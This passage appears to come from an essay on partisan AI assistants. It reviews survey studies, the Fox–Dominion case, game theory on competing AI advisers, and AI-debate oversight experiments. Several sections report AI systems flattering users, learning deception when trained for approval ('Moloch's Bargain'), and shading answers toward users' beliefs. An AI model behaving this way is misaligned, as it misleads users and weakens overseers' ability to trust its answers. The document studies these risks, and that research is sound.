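### What supporters of each party know

The CNN experiment asked about claims that one channel had pushed and the other had ignored. Republicans and Democrats differ much less on the biggest stories. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) had a panel of journalists pick the three most important stories about the federal government each month from Reuters reports. They mixed these with three false stories, taken from the fact-checking site Snopes or made up by the panel. Across 11 monthly surveys, a total of 15,000 participants could earn money by picking out the true stories.

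Given one typical true story and one false one, 82 percent of people would pick the true one. About 47 percent would be at least 90 percent sure of the true story, 3 percent would be just as sure of the false one, and the rest would be less certain. People were only about 2 percentage points more likely to pick a true story when it was favorable to their party than when it was unfavorable. By comparison, an older, white, college-educated man with a high income was 18 points more likely to pick the true story than a younger, non-white woman with a low income and no degree.

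Angelucci and Prat tested only whether people recognized major events that nearly every outlet reported. Angelucci told the American Economic Association that people agree on what is true but "draw completely different conclusions" from it. If assistants' customers are like this, few will want an assistant that denies the month's main events, and more will want one that explains those events in a way that fits their views.

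### Cheering for a side

Surveys that don't pay for correct answers have produced much more pessimistic conclusions. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) quotes researchers who wrote before the 2004 election that supporters of George W. Bush and John Kerry had "profoundly different perceptions of reality". But some people who give a false answer know or at least suspect the truth, and give that answer to support their side.

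Two studies from 2015 tested this by rewarding accuracy. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber asked questions where one answer makes a party look good, such as whether the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When people could also earn money by admitting they did not know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

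Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran two nationally representative surveys on economic conditions for *You Cannot be Serious*. Paying people for correct answers significantly reduced the partisan gap in their answers, as did an on-screen message asking them to be accurate. The researchers conclude that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion.

An invented example shows why it helps to pay people for answering "don't know". Suppose a Democrat would enjoy saying that unemployment rose under a Republican president, and the pleasure is worth 20 cents to her. A correct answer earns $1. If she is 80 percent sure that unemployment fell, she answers honestly, because the honest answer is worth 80 cents and the partisan one 40 cents (a 20 percent chance of the dollar, plus the pleasure). If she is only 55 percent sure, the honest answer is worth 55 cents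 and the partisan one 65, so she gives the partisan answer. If "don't know" paid 70 cents, she would choose it when she was 55 percent sure but not when she was 80 percent sure. Part of the partisan gap that remains when only correct answers are paid may therefore come from people who are unsure and guess in their party's favor.

Payment has its own weakness, since people can give the answer they expect researchers to mark as correct without believing it. A later experiment also found less cheering than earlier work had. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, let people look things up before answering, and cheering made the gap between parties only modestly larger. People favored sources that leaned their way, even when they were paid for correct answers.

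A company that sells a partisan assistant has two kinds of customers. Some repeat their side's claims to cheer for it, though they already half know the truth. They want good arguments and a satisfying tone, which an assistant can supply without giving a false verdict. Others sincerely believe the claims and want the right answer, which they think a friendly source is most likely to give them. Proof that the assistant had made an error would not drive away the first group, but it might drive away the second if it came from someone they trusted.

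### Fox and Dominion

On election night in November 2020, Fox News was the first network to project that Joe Biden would win Arizona. He did win the state, by 10,457 votes, but the projection infuriated many Fox viewers, and some moved to Newsmax, a smaller channel more willing to doubt the result. Messages that later came out in court show that Fox's stars noticed the shift. Tucker Carlson, then its most popular host, wrote that "an alternative like newsmax could be devastating to us".

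In the following weeks, Fox broadcast claims that Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, had rigged the election. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion. In March 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the disputed statements were false, and in April, as the trial was about to begin, Fox settled for $787.5 million, between 5 and 6 percent of its parent company's annual revenue. Newsmax later paid Dominion $67 million.

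Fox faced anger over its accurate call within hours, while it did not have to pay for the false claims until almost two and a half years later. Under the reputation model, Fox would have regained its credibility once the result was certified, but many of its viewers never accepted it.

Dominion won its settlement from Fox without having to persuade any viewers, and the settlement did not require Fox to correct the false claims on air. A court can therefore punish a falsehood that an audience enjoys, but only if the falsehood injures someone who can sue. If the hosts had blamed unnamed officials in unnamed cities, probably no one could have brought a case of this size. The messages in which Fox's staff expressed doubts about the claims also mattered a great deal, because American law makes it hard to win a defamation case against a news organization without evidence that it knew a claim was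 false or recklessly ignored the truth.

### What users reward in an assistant

Developers learn what users like partly from the ratings people give answers during post-training. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people rate answers higher when the answers match their beliefs. Training on these ratings can make a model more sycophantic and less truthful.

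Experiments on finished chatbots have had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 people use an AI to consider or discuss personal conflicts. Those who got flattering replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

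In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on politics with 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and chose the agreeable ones more often. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and increased their certainty. They rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

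That last result may explain why people say they want neutrality but reward agreement. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall prompted models to be neutral, Republicans became slightly more interested in using them. Mainstream models lean left, so an answer closer to the middle is also closer to what Republicans think, and Democrats could see the same change as bias.

Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, but that people enjoyed the chatbots for validating their views. If this holds for commercial products, a company can please its users with warmth and praise while keeping the facts balanced, and would gain little by distorting them. Competing assistants might then agree on the facts more than the popularity of sycophancy suggests.

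Most of these experiments recorded what people said or chose within a single session, and people can easily say they would return. In the eight-week study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the group that said it was less willing to keep using its chatbot did not use it noticeably less.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the users who tried it in advance had seemed to like it. After its release, the public mocked it. People may enjoy each compliment and still lose respect for an assistant that praises everything. But they noticed this flattery because it was absurd, and a slight lean toward what a user already thinks about tariffs would be much harder to spot.

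### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for approval. In simulations, the models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and learned from what won over the audience. As they became more successful, they also became more deceptive in all three settings.

| Setting | Gain from training | What rose with it |
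|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The increases are relative to the models' rates before training. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation before training, an increase of 188.6 percent would bring the number to about 6. Most posts could therefore still be accurate after such an increase.

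The models deceived without being asked to, even when their instructions explicitly told them to stay truthful. A developer that trains a model for popularity therefore can't rely on a line in the system prompt to keep it honest, and could end up with a slanted assistant without intending to build one.

A simulated audience is useful for finding such a mechanism because researchers can run thousands of contests cheaply, change one thing at a time, and test deceptive messages without misleading real voters. But the size of the effect depends on how closely the audience resembles people. A language model playing a voter may respond to a confident statistic that a real voter would ignore, or fail to respond to a cliché that would put a real voter off.

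A greater limitation is that the simulated audience responds only to the message and never learns if it was false. The buyer never discovers that the product is worse than advertised, and the voter never hears a rival expose the lie. In the reputation example, this is equivalent to setting the chance of later checking at zero. *Moloch's Bargain* is strong evidence that competition for approval can erode honesty when nothing else restrains it, but it can't show how much checking, reputation or threat of a lawsuit would prevent this.

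The models in the experiment were also trying to sell or promote something, whereas people who ask an assistant a question usually expect information. The results apply most directly to an assistant run by a campaign, or to one that its developer trains heavily on user ratings and time spent using it.

### How the market for assistants differs from the market for news

People buy a partisan newspaper or watch a partisan channel for the news itself. Most people who pay for an assistant want help with code, documents or research. Slant should therefore affect an assistant's revenue less than a newspaper's, so a company has little to gain or lose by slanting a general assistant.

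Switching is easy in both markets, since a viewer can change the channel and a user can paste the same question into a free rival. The Fox viewers show that people don't always want to switch, even when it is easy. Television may be an extreme case, since David Broockman and David Rothschild found that partisan bubbles in television news were stronger and more persistent than those online, according to Poynter (2022). But people reading news online move between many sites, while a person with a favourite assistant gets one answer at a time from one source. An assistant that stores its user's projects and preferences is also harder to leave than a television channel.

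AI companies have so far fared better in defamation cases than Fox did. ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because it warns users about errors and because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. When a model invents a claim, usually no one at the company knows about it, so there is no equivalent of the Fox hosts' messages.

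If a developer deliberately slanted its model by telling it to repeat a falsehood about a named company, the system prompt would be evidence against the developer. Defamation law gives developers a reason to avoid such instructions, but it doesn't cover a false unemployment rate or a false account of the climate, because these don't injure a particular person or company.

Users of assistants also discover some errors much faster than newspaper readers do. Faulty code fails when it runs, and a bad recipe fails the same evening. Political errors rarely become obvious this way. Suppose a user asks 95 practical questions and 5 political ones, and the assistant gets only 2 wrong, both political. If the user notices only practical errors, the assistant appears to have a perfect record, which gives the user reason to trust its political answers too.

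Cable channels don't earn trust in this way, because they do nothing else for their viewers that the viewers could check. A widely used general assistant could therefore mislead people about politics more effectively than Fox or CNN can, if its developer chose to. An assistant that people use only for politics, as some may use Arya, has no record of other work that its users could check. They choose it largely for its views and rarely see it fail, so the history of partisan news is a better guide to its future than to ChatGPT's.

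## Whether rival advisers with opposed interests reveal the truth in theory

A court that hears both sides can reach a sound verdict even if neither lawyer is impartial. Similarly, a user might learn the truth from two partisan assistants without being able to trust either. Economists have studied when this should happen. They call the party with information the sender and the party that must use it to decide the receiver. Here the senders are the assistants, or the companies behind them, and the receiver is the user.

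### Hiding evidence and forging it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study senders whose evidence is verifiable, so they can hide it but not forge it. *Strategic Argumentation* gives examples such as a journalist who omits unfavourable facts about a candidate and a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis.

Suppose a user reads reports on whether a tariff raised prices and scores each one by how strongly it suggests that the tariff did. There are four reports, with scores of +3, +2, −1 and −2, so a user who read them all would reach a total of +2. A progressive assistant aims to make the user's total as high as possible, and a conservative one aims to make it as low as possible.

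A trusting user who asks only the progressive assistant sees +3 and +2 and reaches +5. One who asks only the conservative assistant reaches −3. A user who asks both sees all four reports and reaches +2, although neither assistant was arguing for that result. She doesn't need to know how many reports exist or which side each assistant is on, because each assistant shows any report that the other hides.

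A sceptical user can do just as well with one assistant. Suppose she knows that there are four reports, that scores run from −3 to +3, and that the assistant wants a high total. She can then count every missing report as −3.

| Reports the progressive assistant shows | Trusting user's total | Sceptical user's total |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +2 | +5 | −1 |
| +3, +2, −1 | +4 | +1 |
| All four | +2 | +2 |

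The assistant does best by showing two reports to the trusting user and all four to the sceptical one. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the receiver is sophisticated and well informed. When she is not, competition is not always enough, but it can make up for her lack of sophistication if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Hardly anyone knows how many studies of a tariff exist, so most users of political assistants would have to rely on the assistants' opposed interests rather than their own scepticism. But if a fifth report showed that senators from both parties had taken money from the steel industry, neither party would want its assistant to mention it. Opposed interests also can't correct a mistake that both assistants learned from the same text.

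The result is different if the assistants can forge evidence. Suppose each one states a total that the user can't check. The progressive assistant says whatever raises the user's estimate most, and the conservative one says whatever lowers it most. Each one's goal is the same whether or not the tariff raised prices, so what it says doesn't depend on the truth. The user therefore learns nothing, even from hearing both.

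An assistant can support some claims with evidence that anyone can open, such as a link to the official price index, but other claims, such as what most economists privately think, are very hard to check. An invented figure falls in between, because it can mislead people until someone looks it up. Milgrom and Roberts's result therefore applies best to claims that people can check against a public record.

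### When more senders mean more information

A later theory, Bayesian persuasion, assumes that senders commit in advance to what they will reveal in each situation, and that the receiver knows this policy. It suits AI fairly well, since a developer settles much of how a model will answer before anyone uses it.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that in this setting competition can increase or reduce the information that reaches the receiver. Competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their aims, if a certain condition holds. Roughly, each sender must be able to add to what the others reveal, up to anything the whole group could reveal together. Any sender who prefers a better-informed receiver can then bring that about alone, because no sender can take back what another has disclosed.

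Assistants with different sources may not meet the condition. Suppose one can search posts on X, another can search a newspaper archive, and only the two sources together would show that a politician had changed his story. Neither assistant can show this alone, so each may stay silent even if both would gain from revealing it.

People in a laboratory behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared a single sender with two rivals who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two rivals together revealed more than the single sender, and the first rival relied less on deliberately vague signals. In the mathematical model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders compete to have their proposals chosen, and each discloses more as the number of rivals grows. Disclosure becomes complete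 only as the number of senders approaches infinity, while the market for assistants has a handful of large companies.

### A push to the left and a push to the right

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI companies. They ask whether a user can do as well with several assistants that serve their makers' interests as with one perfectly aligned assistant, whose goals exactly match hers.

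In their game, each company first fixes how its model will converse. The user learns how every model behaves, decides how to question them, and talks to them about facts available to them but not to her. She then takes an action, such as voting for a policy. Everyone's payoff depends on her action and the facts. Collina and colleagues study the game's equilibria, where no company would gain by changing only its own model.

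Their main condition is that the user's interest is close to a weighted mix of the companies' interests:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* ≈ *u*

where *u* is the user's payoff, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the companies' payoffs, the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, and *c* is any constant. The largest gap between the two sides, over all actions and facts, is ε. Nobody has to know the weights. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its sponsor's drug, and the sales motives cancel out.

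Political motives can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a user must vote for a progressive or a conservative housing policy and wants the one that will build more homes. She gets 10 points if she chooses correctly and nothing otherwise. Two companies share her interest, but the left-leaning one gets an extra 15 points if she votes for the progressive policy, and the right-leaning one gets an extra 15 if she votes for the conservative policy.

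| Policy that builds more homes | Her vote | User | Left company | Right company | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Progressive | 10 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Progressive | Conservative | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Conservative | Progressive | 0 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Conservative | Conservative | 10 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

The companies' average payoff is always 7.5 points above the user's, so ε is zero, even though each company cares more about its own side than about her.

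Suppose the user starts out 60 percent sure that the progressive policy builds more homes. If neither assistant tells her anything useful, she votes for it and gets 6 points on average, while the left company gets 21 and the right company gets 6. The right company can raise its average to 16 by revealing the truth, so it will. The left company's average then falls to 19, but it can't take the information back, and the user gets the full 10 points.

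The right-wing company would rather mislead her. It could recommend the conservative policy whenever that policy is better and also in two-thirds of the cases when it is worse. The recommendation would then be correct half the time, and if she followed it, the company would average 18. The left-wing company would get only 9, but it could get 19 by revealing the truth. Each company therefore has a reason to expose the other's half-truths.

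Collina and colleagues' first result is that if a perfectly aligned assistant could show the user her best choice, then in every equilibrium she gets at most 2ε less than that assistant would give her. To see why, suppose she fell more than 2ε short in some equilibrium. If any one company switched to a fully honest model, the effect on her would be the same whichever company it was. Her payoff would rise by more than 2ε, so the weighted average of the companies' payoffs would rise too. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, so this could not have been an equilibrium.

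The two pushes don't have to be equal to cancel. If the right company got an extra 30 points instead of 15, the pushes would cancel with a weight of two-thirds on the left company and one-third on the right. A single right-leaning company could likewise balance several left-leaning ones.

But if both companies get the extra 15 points for a progressive vote, no choice of weights can cancel it. When both assistants stay silent, each company averages 21 points, and either company would drop to 19 if its assistant revealed the truth. So both stay silent, and the user gets 6. The smallest possible ε is now 7.5, so the guarantee is 10 minus 15 points, which is worthless. The user could still learn the truth if both assistants happened to reveal everything. That is also an equilibrium, because neither assistant could hide anything by changing alone, but both companies would prefer the silent one.

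Companies that all favor the same answer can act like a single adviser. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who tries to get as many yes-or-no questions right as she can, with help from one assistant whose goal is to get her to answer yes as often as possible. An assistant that pursues this goal as well as it can closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. A user who would get 6 out of 10 right alone could reach 8 at most. If the answers are unrelated to one another, she gains nothing.

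The condition depends on what companies want users to do, so finding that most assistants lean left in tests of opinion does not show that it fails. One company that wanted users to move right could be enough to meet it. The condition is more likely to fail on questions where the whole industry has the same interest, such as whether stricter regulation of AI companies would do any good. Adding another company with that interest would not help.

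### Users who choose one assistant

The first result assumes that the user can consult every assistant and draws perfect conclusions from what she hears. Collina and colleagues' second result relaxes this assumption. The user tells each assistant at every turn how good she thinks each option is, then usually picks the one that looks best. She still does almost as well as possible in every equilibrium, provided that her knowledge overlaps enough with the assistants' knowledge.

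However, the proven bound is very loose. For a choice between two options, with ε equal to zero, it guarantees a payoff within 0.2 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than a trillion trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Telling an assistant what you think may also make its answers less accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

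The third result is closer to how people use assistants. The user compares all the assistants, chooses the one that serves her best, and talks only to that one. In every equilibrium she again gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, and this result needs no extra assumption about who knows what. If she were doing worse, some company would gain by offering a better model and winning her over. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly finds, in a different model, that a receiver who chooses one sender gets the full benefit of the available information whenever senders are even slightly unsure of one another's aims.

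Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of this market with up to six companies. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases she gained a lot when a second company joined the first.

But the companies have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who knows that two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who thinks he is the only one speaking says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who also thinks he is the only one speaking calls every innocent client innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. After hearing both lawyers, the judge is right two-thirds of the time, no more often than if she had convicted everyone. Had the prosecutor known the defence lawyer's policy, he could have gained by telling the judge that just a few of the innocent defendants were innocent,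 which would have led her to convict everyone else. The defence lawyer would then have wanted to change his policy too. By the first result, the two lawyers reach an equilibrium only when the judge learns enough to decide every case correctly.

Users who compare answers from ChatGPT and Grok therefore can't count on this benefit unless each company takes the other's answers into account. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and note that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. They also assume that companies commit to how their models behave. This assumption suits a model that is expensive to retrain, but a company can rewrite a system prompt overnight, as xAI seems to have done with Grok. If users can't know an assistant's policy in advance, its answers become more like the unverifiable talk in the tariff example.

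### Whether real models meet the condition

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on a 2023 dataset of Pew Research Center opinion polls that also contains answers from nine language models. They used each person's answers to represent her interests and the models' answers to represent the companies' interests. A weighted mix of models matched people's answers better than the best single model, and the match generally improved as they added models.

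They also wrote 100 variations of a prompt that told a model to rate films like an average viewer. Measured against real viewers' average ratings, the best weighted mix of the model's ratings had an error 71 to 75 percent smaller than that of the best single variation. A plain average of all the variations did worse than the best single one. So having many models helps only if some weighting of them fits the user, and a simple majority vote among assistants may not produce that weighting.

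Both tests measure average error, whereas the theorems assume the error is small for every action and every set of facts. The tested models are also older than most now on sale, and their poll answers do not show what their makers want users to do.

A market could also meet the condition by chance, if every company tried to serve the user and erred in a random direction. But Collina and colleagues' formula requires 254 independent companies for a 95 percent probability that ε is at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with only two actions and two possible states of the world. The market has far fewer companies, and models trained on similar text don't err independently. Two companies with opposite political aims could more realistically meet the condition.

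### One model for everyone or a separate answer for each user

The first paper covers a single user, or many who all want the same thing. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows users to want different things. It compares companies that can give each user a separate version of their model with companies that must offer everyone the same public model.

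A made-up version of their example shows why this matters. Suppose a polling place has moved to one of 20 addresses, and only the assistants know which. A progressive voter and a conservative voter each get 10 points for finding it, 1 for staying at home and nothing for going to the wrong address. A guess is worth half a point on average, so a voter who learns nothing stays at home. The progressive company gets 1 point if the progressive voter finds the place and 3 if the conservative voter stays at home. The conservative company's payoffs are the same with the voters swapped.

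With public models, both companies withhold the address and get 3 points each. If either published it, both voters would find it, and that company would get only 1 point. As a result, each voter gets 1 point instead of 10.

With personalized models, the progressive company can tell only the progressive voter where the polling place is, which raises the company's payoff from 3 to 4. The conservative company has the same reason to tell the conservative voter. Both voters then find it and get 10 points, while each company ends up with 1. The companies would be better off if both kept quiet, but neither has a reason to. Collina and colleagues compare this to markets where firms can charge each customer a different price, and competition for each customer drives prices down.

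They prove that with personalization, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned assistant. The theorem requires a version of the weighted-mix condition to hold for each user separately, but only some of the companies have to satisfy it, so new companies can't undo the guarantee. A new user whose interests no company shares can't undo it either, although such a user can when models are public. The comparison is with an aligned assistant that knows only what every company in the mix knows. If only one company had access to certain posts on X, the guarantee would not cover what users could learn from them.

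Public models can also work, but they need a stricter condition. Each company's interest must be a positive mix of its users' interests, so that it never gains from keeping anyone ignorant. A company that wants the other side's voters to stay home fails this condition.

The sequel tested these conditions on the same polling data, with demographic groups as the users. Among the political groups, "Very Conservative" Americans were consistently the hardest to match with any mix of models. A capable right-leaning assistant might help them most, including those who never use it, because other assistants would have to compete for them.

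This view of personalization is more hopeful than the audit results, in which assistants shifted their answers toward users' politics by amounts ranging from barely visible to large. But the theorem covers whether each user makes a good choice by her own standards, and people can do that without knowing the same facts.

Suppose a higher minimum wage would eliminate 3 percent of jobs. One voter would oppose it if the loss were above 1 percent, and another only if it were above 5 percent. An assistant could tell the first voter that the loss is above 1 percent and the second that it is below 5 percent. Both statements are true, and each voter would vote the same way if given the exact figure. But the first might think the policy destroys many jobs, while the second thinks it destroys few. So personalized assistants that serve every user perfectly can agree on each individual claim and still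 tell people different things.

### Whether users can judge an assistant

All these guarantees depend on the user knowing how well each assistant would serve her. A company usually advertises its model's scores in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but these scores are little evidence of how well it answers questions about trade policy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company whose model is less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. The user doesn't know this, and the company wants her to believe the advertising.

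They find that honest answers are never the company's best policy, however users check them. Suppose a user thinks a tariff raised prices by 2 percent, and the model's best estimate is 3 percent. A highly reliable model would give its evidence more weight, so its estimates would often be far from what the user believes. A less reliable model's estimates should stay closer to her belief, so an answer near 2 percent makes the model look less reliable. The company therefore gains by exaggerating the difference and reporting a figure above 3 percent.

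The size of the exaggeration depends on how often users check. Suppose the advertised model would give its own evidence 80 percent of the weight and the user's belief 20 percent, but the real model's evidence deserves only 40 percent. Under Cheng and Reshidi's formulas, the best answer for the company is about 3.4 percent if nobody checks and still about 3.15 percent if users check every answer.

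People often check an answer only when it surprises them. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting at least some answers toward what users expect. The model might then report 2.7 percent instead of 3 to a user who expected a lower figure, while a user who expected 4 percent could get an answer above 3 from the same evidence. Neither user would see a reason to check, and this could happen without the company intending to please them.

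Cheng and Reshidi also cite work by Gentzkow and others on people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. Even a slight bias in that reasoning leads them to trust like-minded sources too much. If conservatives and progressives both choose assistants this way, each group can conclude that its own assistant is the most accurate.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

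The theorems guarantee that users get what they want, which may not be the truth. Suppose a user gets 10 points for holding a correct belief about a policy and 5 for keeping the belief she already has. If that belief is wrong, she gains by changing her mind. If keeping it is worth 12 points instead, she does better to keep it even when an honest assistant shows her that it is wrong. An assistant that shared her interests perfectly would then have no reason to correct her.

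Two users of this kind with opposite beliefs could both be fully satisfied and never agree. Competition would not lead them to agree, because neither would switch to a company with a more accurate assistant. This is most likely in politics, where a false belief rarely does much harm to the person who holds it. El and Zou make a related point about companies, noting that the harm from disinformation usually falls on the public unless a court finds the company liable.

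Experiments outside politics are more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a standard language model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's choices more alike on average and more accurate where there was a correct answer. The paper found little evidence that letting users choose their assistant made sycophancy more harmful. It notes that sycophancy may confirm people's views more on subjects tied to their identity, and cites Rathje and colleagues' political experiments as suggestive evidence.

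The polling tests in the two papers by Collina and colleagues do not show what users want either. In these tests, an answer is good for a user if she, or her demographic group, already tends to give it. By that standard, a market could serve very liberal and very conservative Americans equally well by telling each group what it already believes.

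## What happens when opposed models argue before a judge

The theory of rival advisers mostly assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. AI safety researchers have tested whether real people can do this, because they want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their debates, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A voter who listens to two partisan assistants has much the same problem as the judge.

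*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things, and each model learns to win as often as possible. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

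An example, adapted from one of theirs about counting prime numbers, shows why it might be. Suppose an assistant says that a relief programme paid out $5 billion in a million separate payments, when the true total is $4 billion. A judge can't check a million payments, but the opponent can ask the assistant how much went out in the first half million and how much in the second. The two figures must add up to $5 billion, so at least one is false, and the opponent points to it and asks for that half to be split again. After 20 splits they reach a single payment, which the judge can look up. The liar has to give a consistent account of every part of the total to an opponent who needs to find only one false part.

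Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits and a computer program as the judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge could see six. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time, whereas the judge identified only 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and when it could instead change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the time. An assistant that hints at a false claim without stating it may be harder to refute for the same reason.

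In the original proposal, the models choose which answers to defend and may choose the same one. In most later experiments, the researchers assign the sides, so one model always has to defend a false answer. A partisan assistant is in that position whenever the truth is embarrassing for its party. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They normally assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

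### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story to the judges, and software checked the quotations.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

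The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the model judges more accurate in debates, where both sides became more persuasive, but less accurate in consultancy, where a single model argued unopposed.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues widened the test to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and used models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Judges who could read the source text also did better than judges who heard a debate about it. For a claim with a simple public record, a user would probably do better to read the record than to listen to two assistants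 argue over it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the single adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how an ordinary assistant behaves. The adviser chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught far more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

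### Disputed claims about Covid-19

The judge had no reason to want one answer over another on any of these questions. Irving and colleagues had worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, in which case no argument could persuade a judge to give up a false belief.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. The models had sources to cite, and the single copy's instructions put winning ahead of "absolute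 honesty". There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Overall, judges ended up 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. This difference was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, but the 5-point difference could be due to chance, and so could the gap between the two groups.

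The groups were about equally accurate at the start because the claims were fairly specific. One was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. A mask sceptic could easily judge that claim more accurately than someone who believes in masks. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about claims that split the two sides cleanly, such as the claim that vaccines killed more people than they saved.

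The two groups' accuracy differed by 2 points after debates and by 8 points after advice from the single adviser. Even with equal accuracy, the groups could have disagreed by being wrong about different claims.

In about half of the single-adviser sessions, the adviser happened to argue for what the judge already thought. These sessions most closely resemble a loyal user consulting a partisan assistant. The judges' accuracy barely changed, from 60 percent before to 61 percent after. Only 19 percent of the judges who started out wrong changed their minds, and 10 percent of those who started out right gave up their answer.

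An adviser that contradicted the judge had much more effect. 75 percent of judges accepted the correction when the adviser was right, but half of the judges abandoned a correct answer when it was wrong (61 percent of the mainstream judges and 39 percent of the sceptics). The judges were too willing to believe a confident adviser, and did not simply believe what they wanted to hear.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people are and whether they are right. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.27 to 0.23. The single adviser worsened it from 0.27 to 0.34, so those judges would have scored better by always saying "50 percent."

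Only language models judged the study's claims about climate change. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced their accuracy. Debate was more robust, although GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on which side spoke first.

### A larger experiment with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 507 people, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments rather than political disputes. Each person judged only one exchange, so earlier debates could not influence their judgment.

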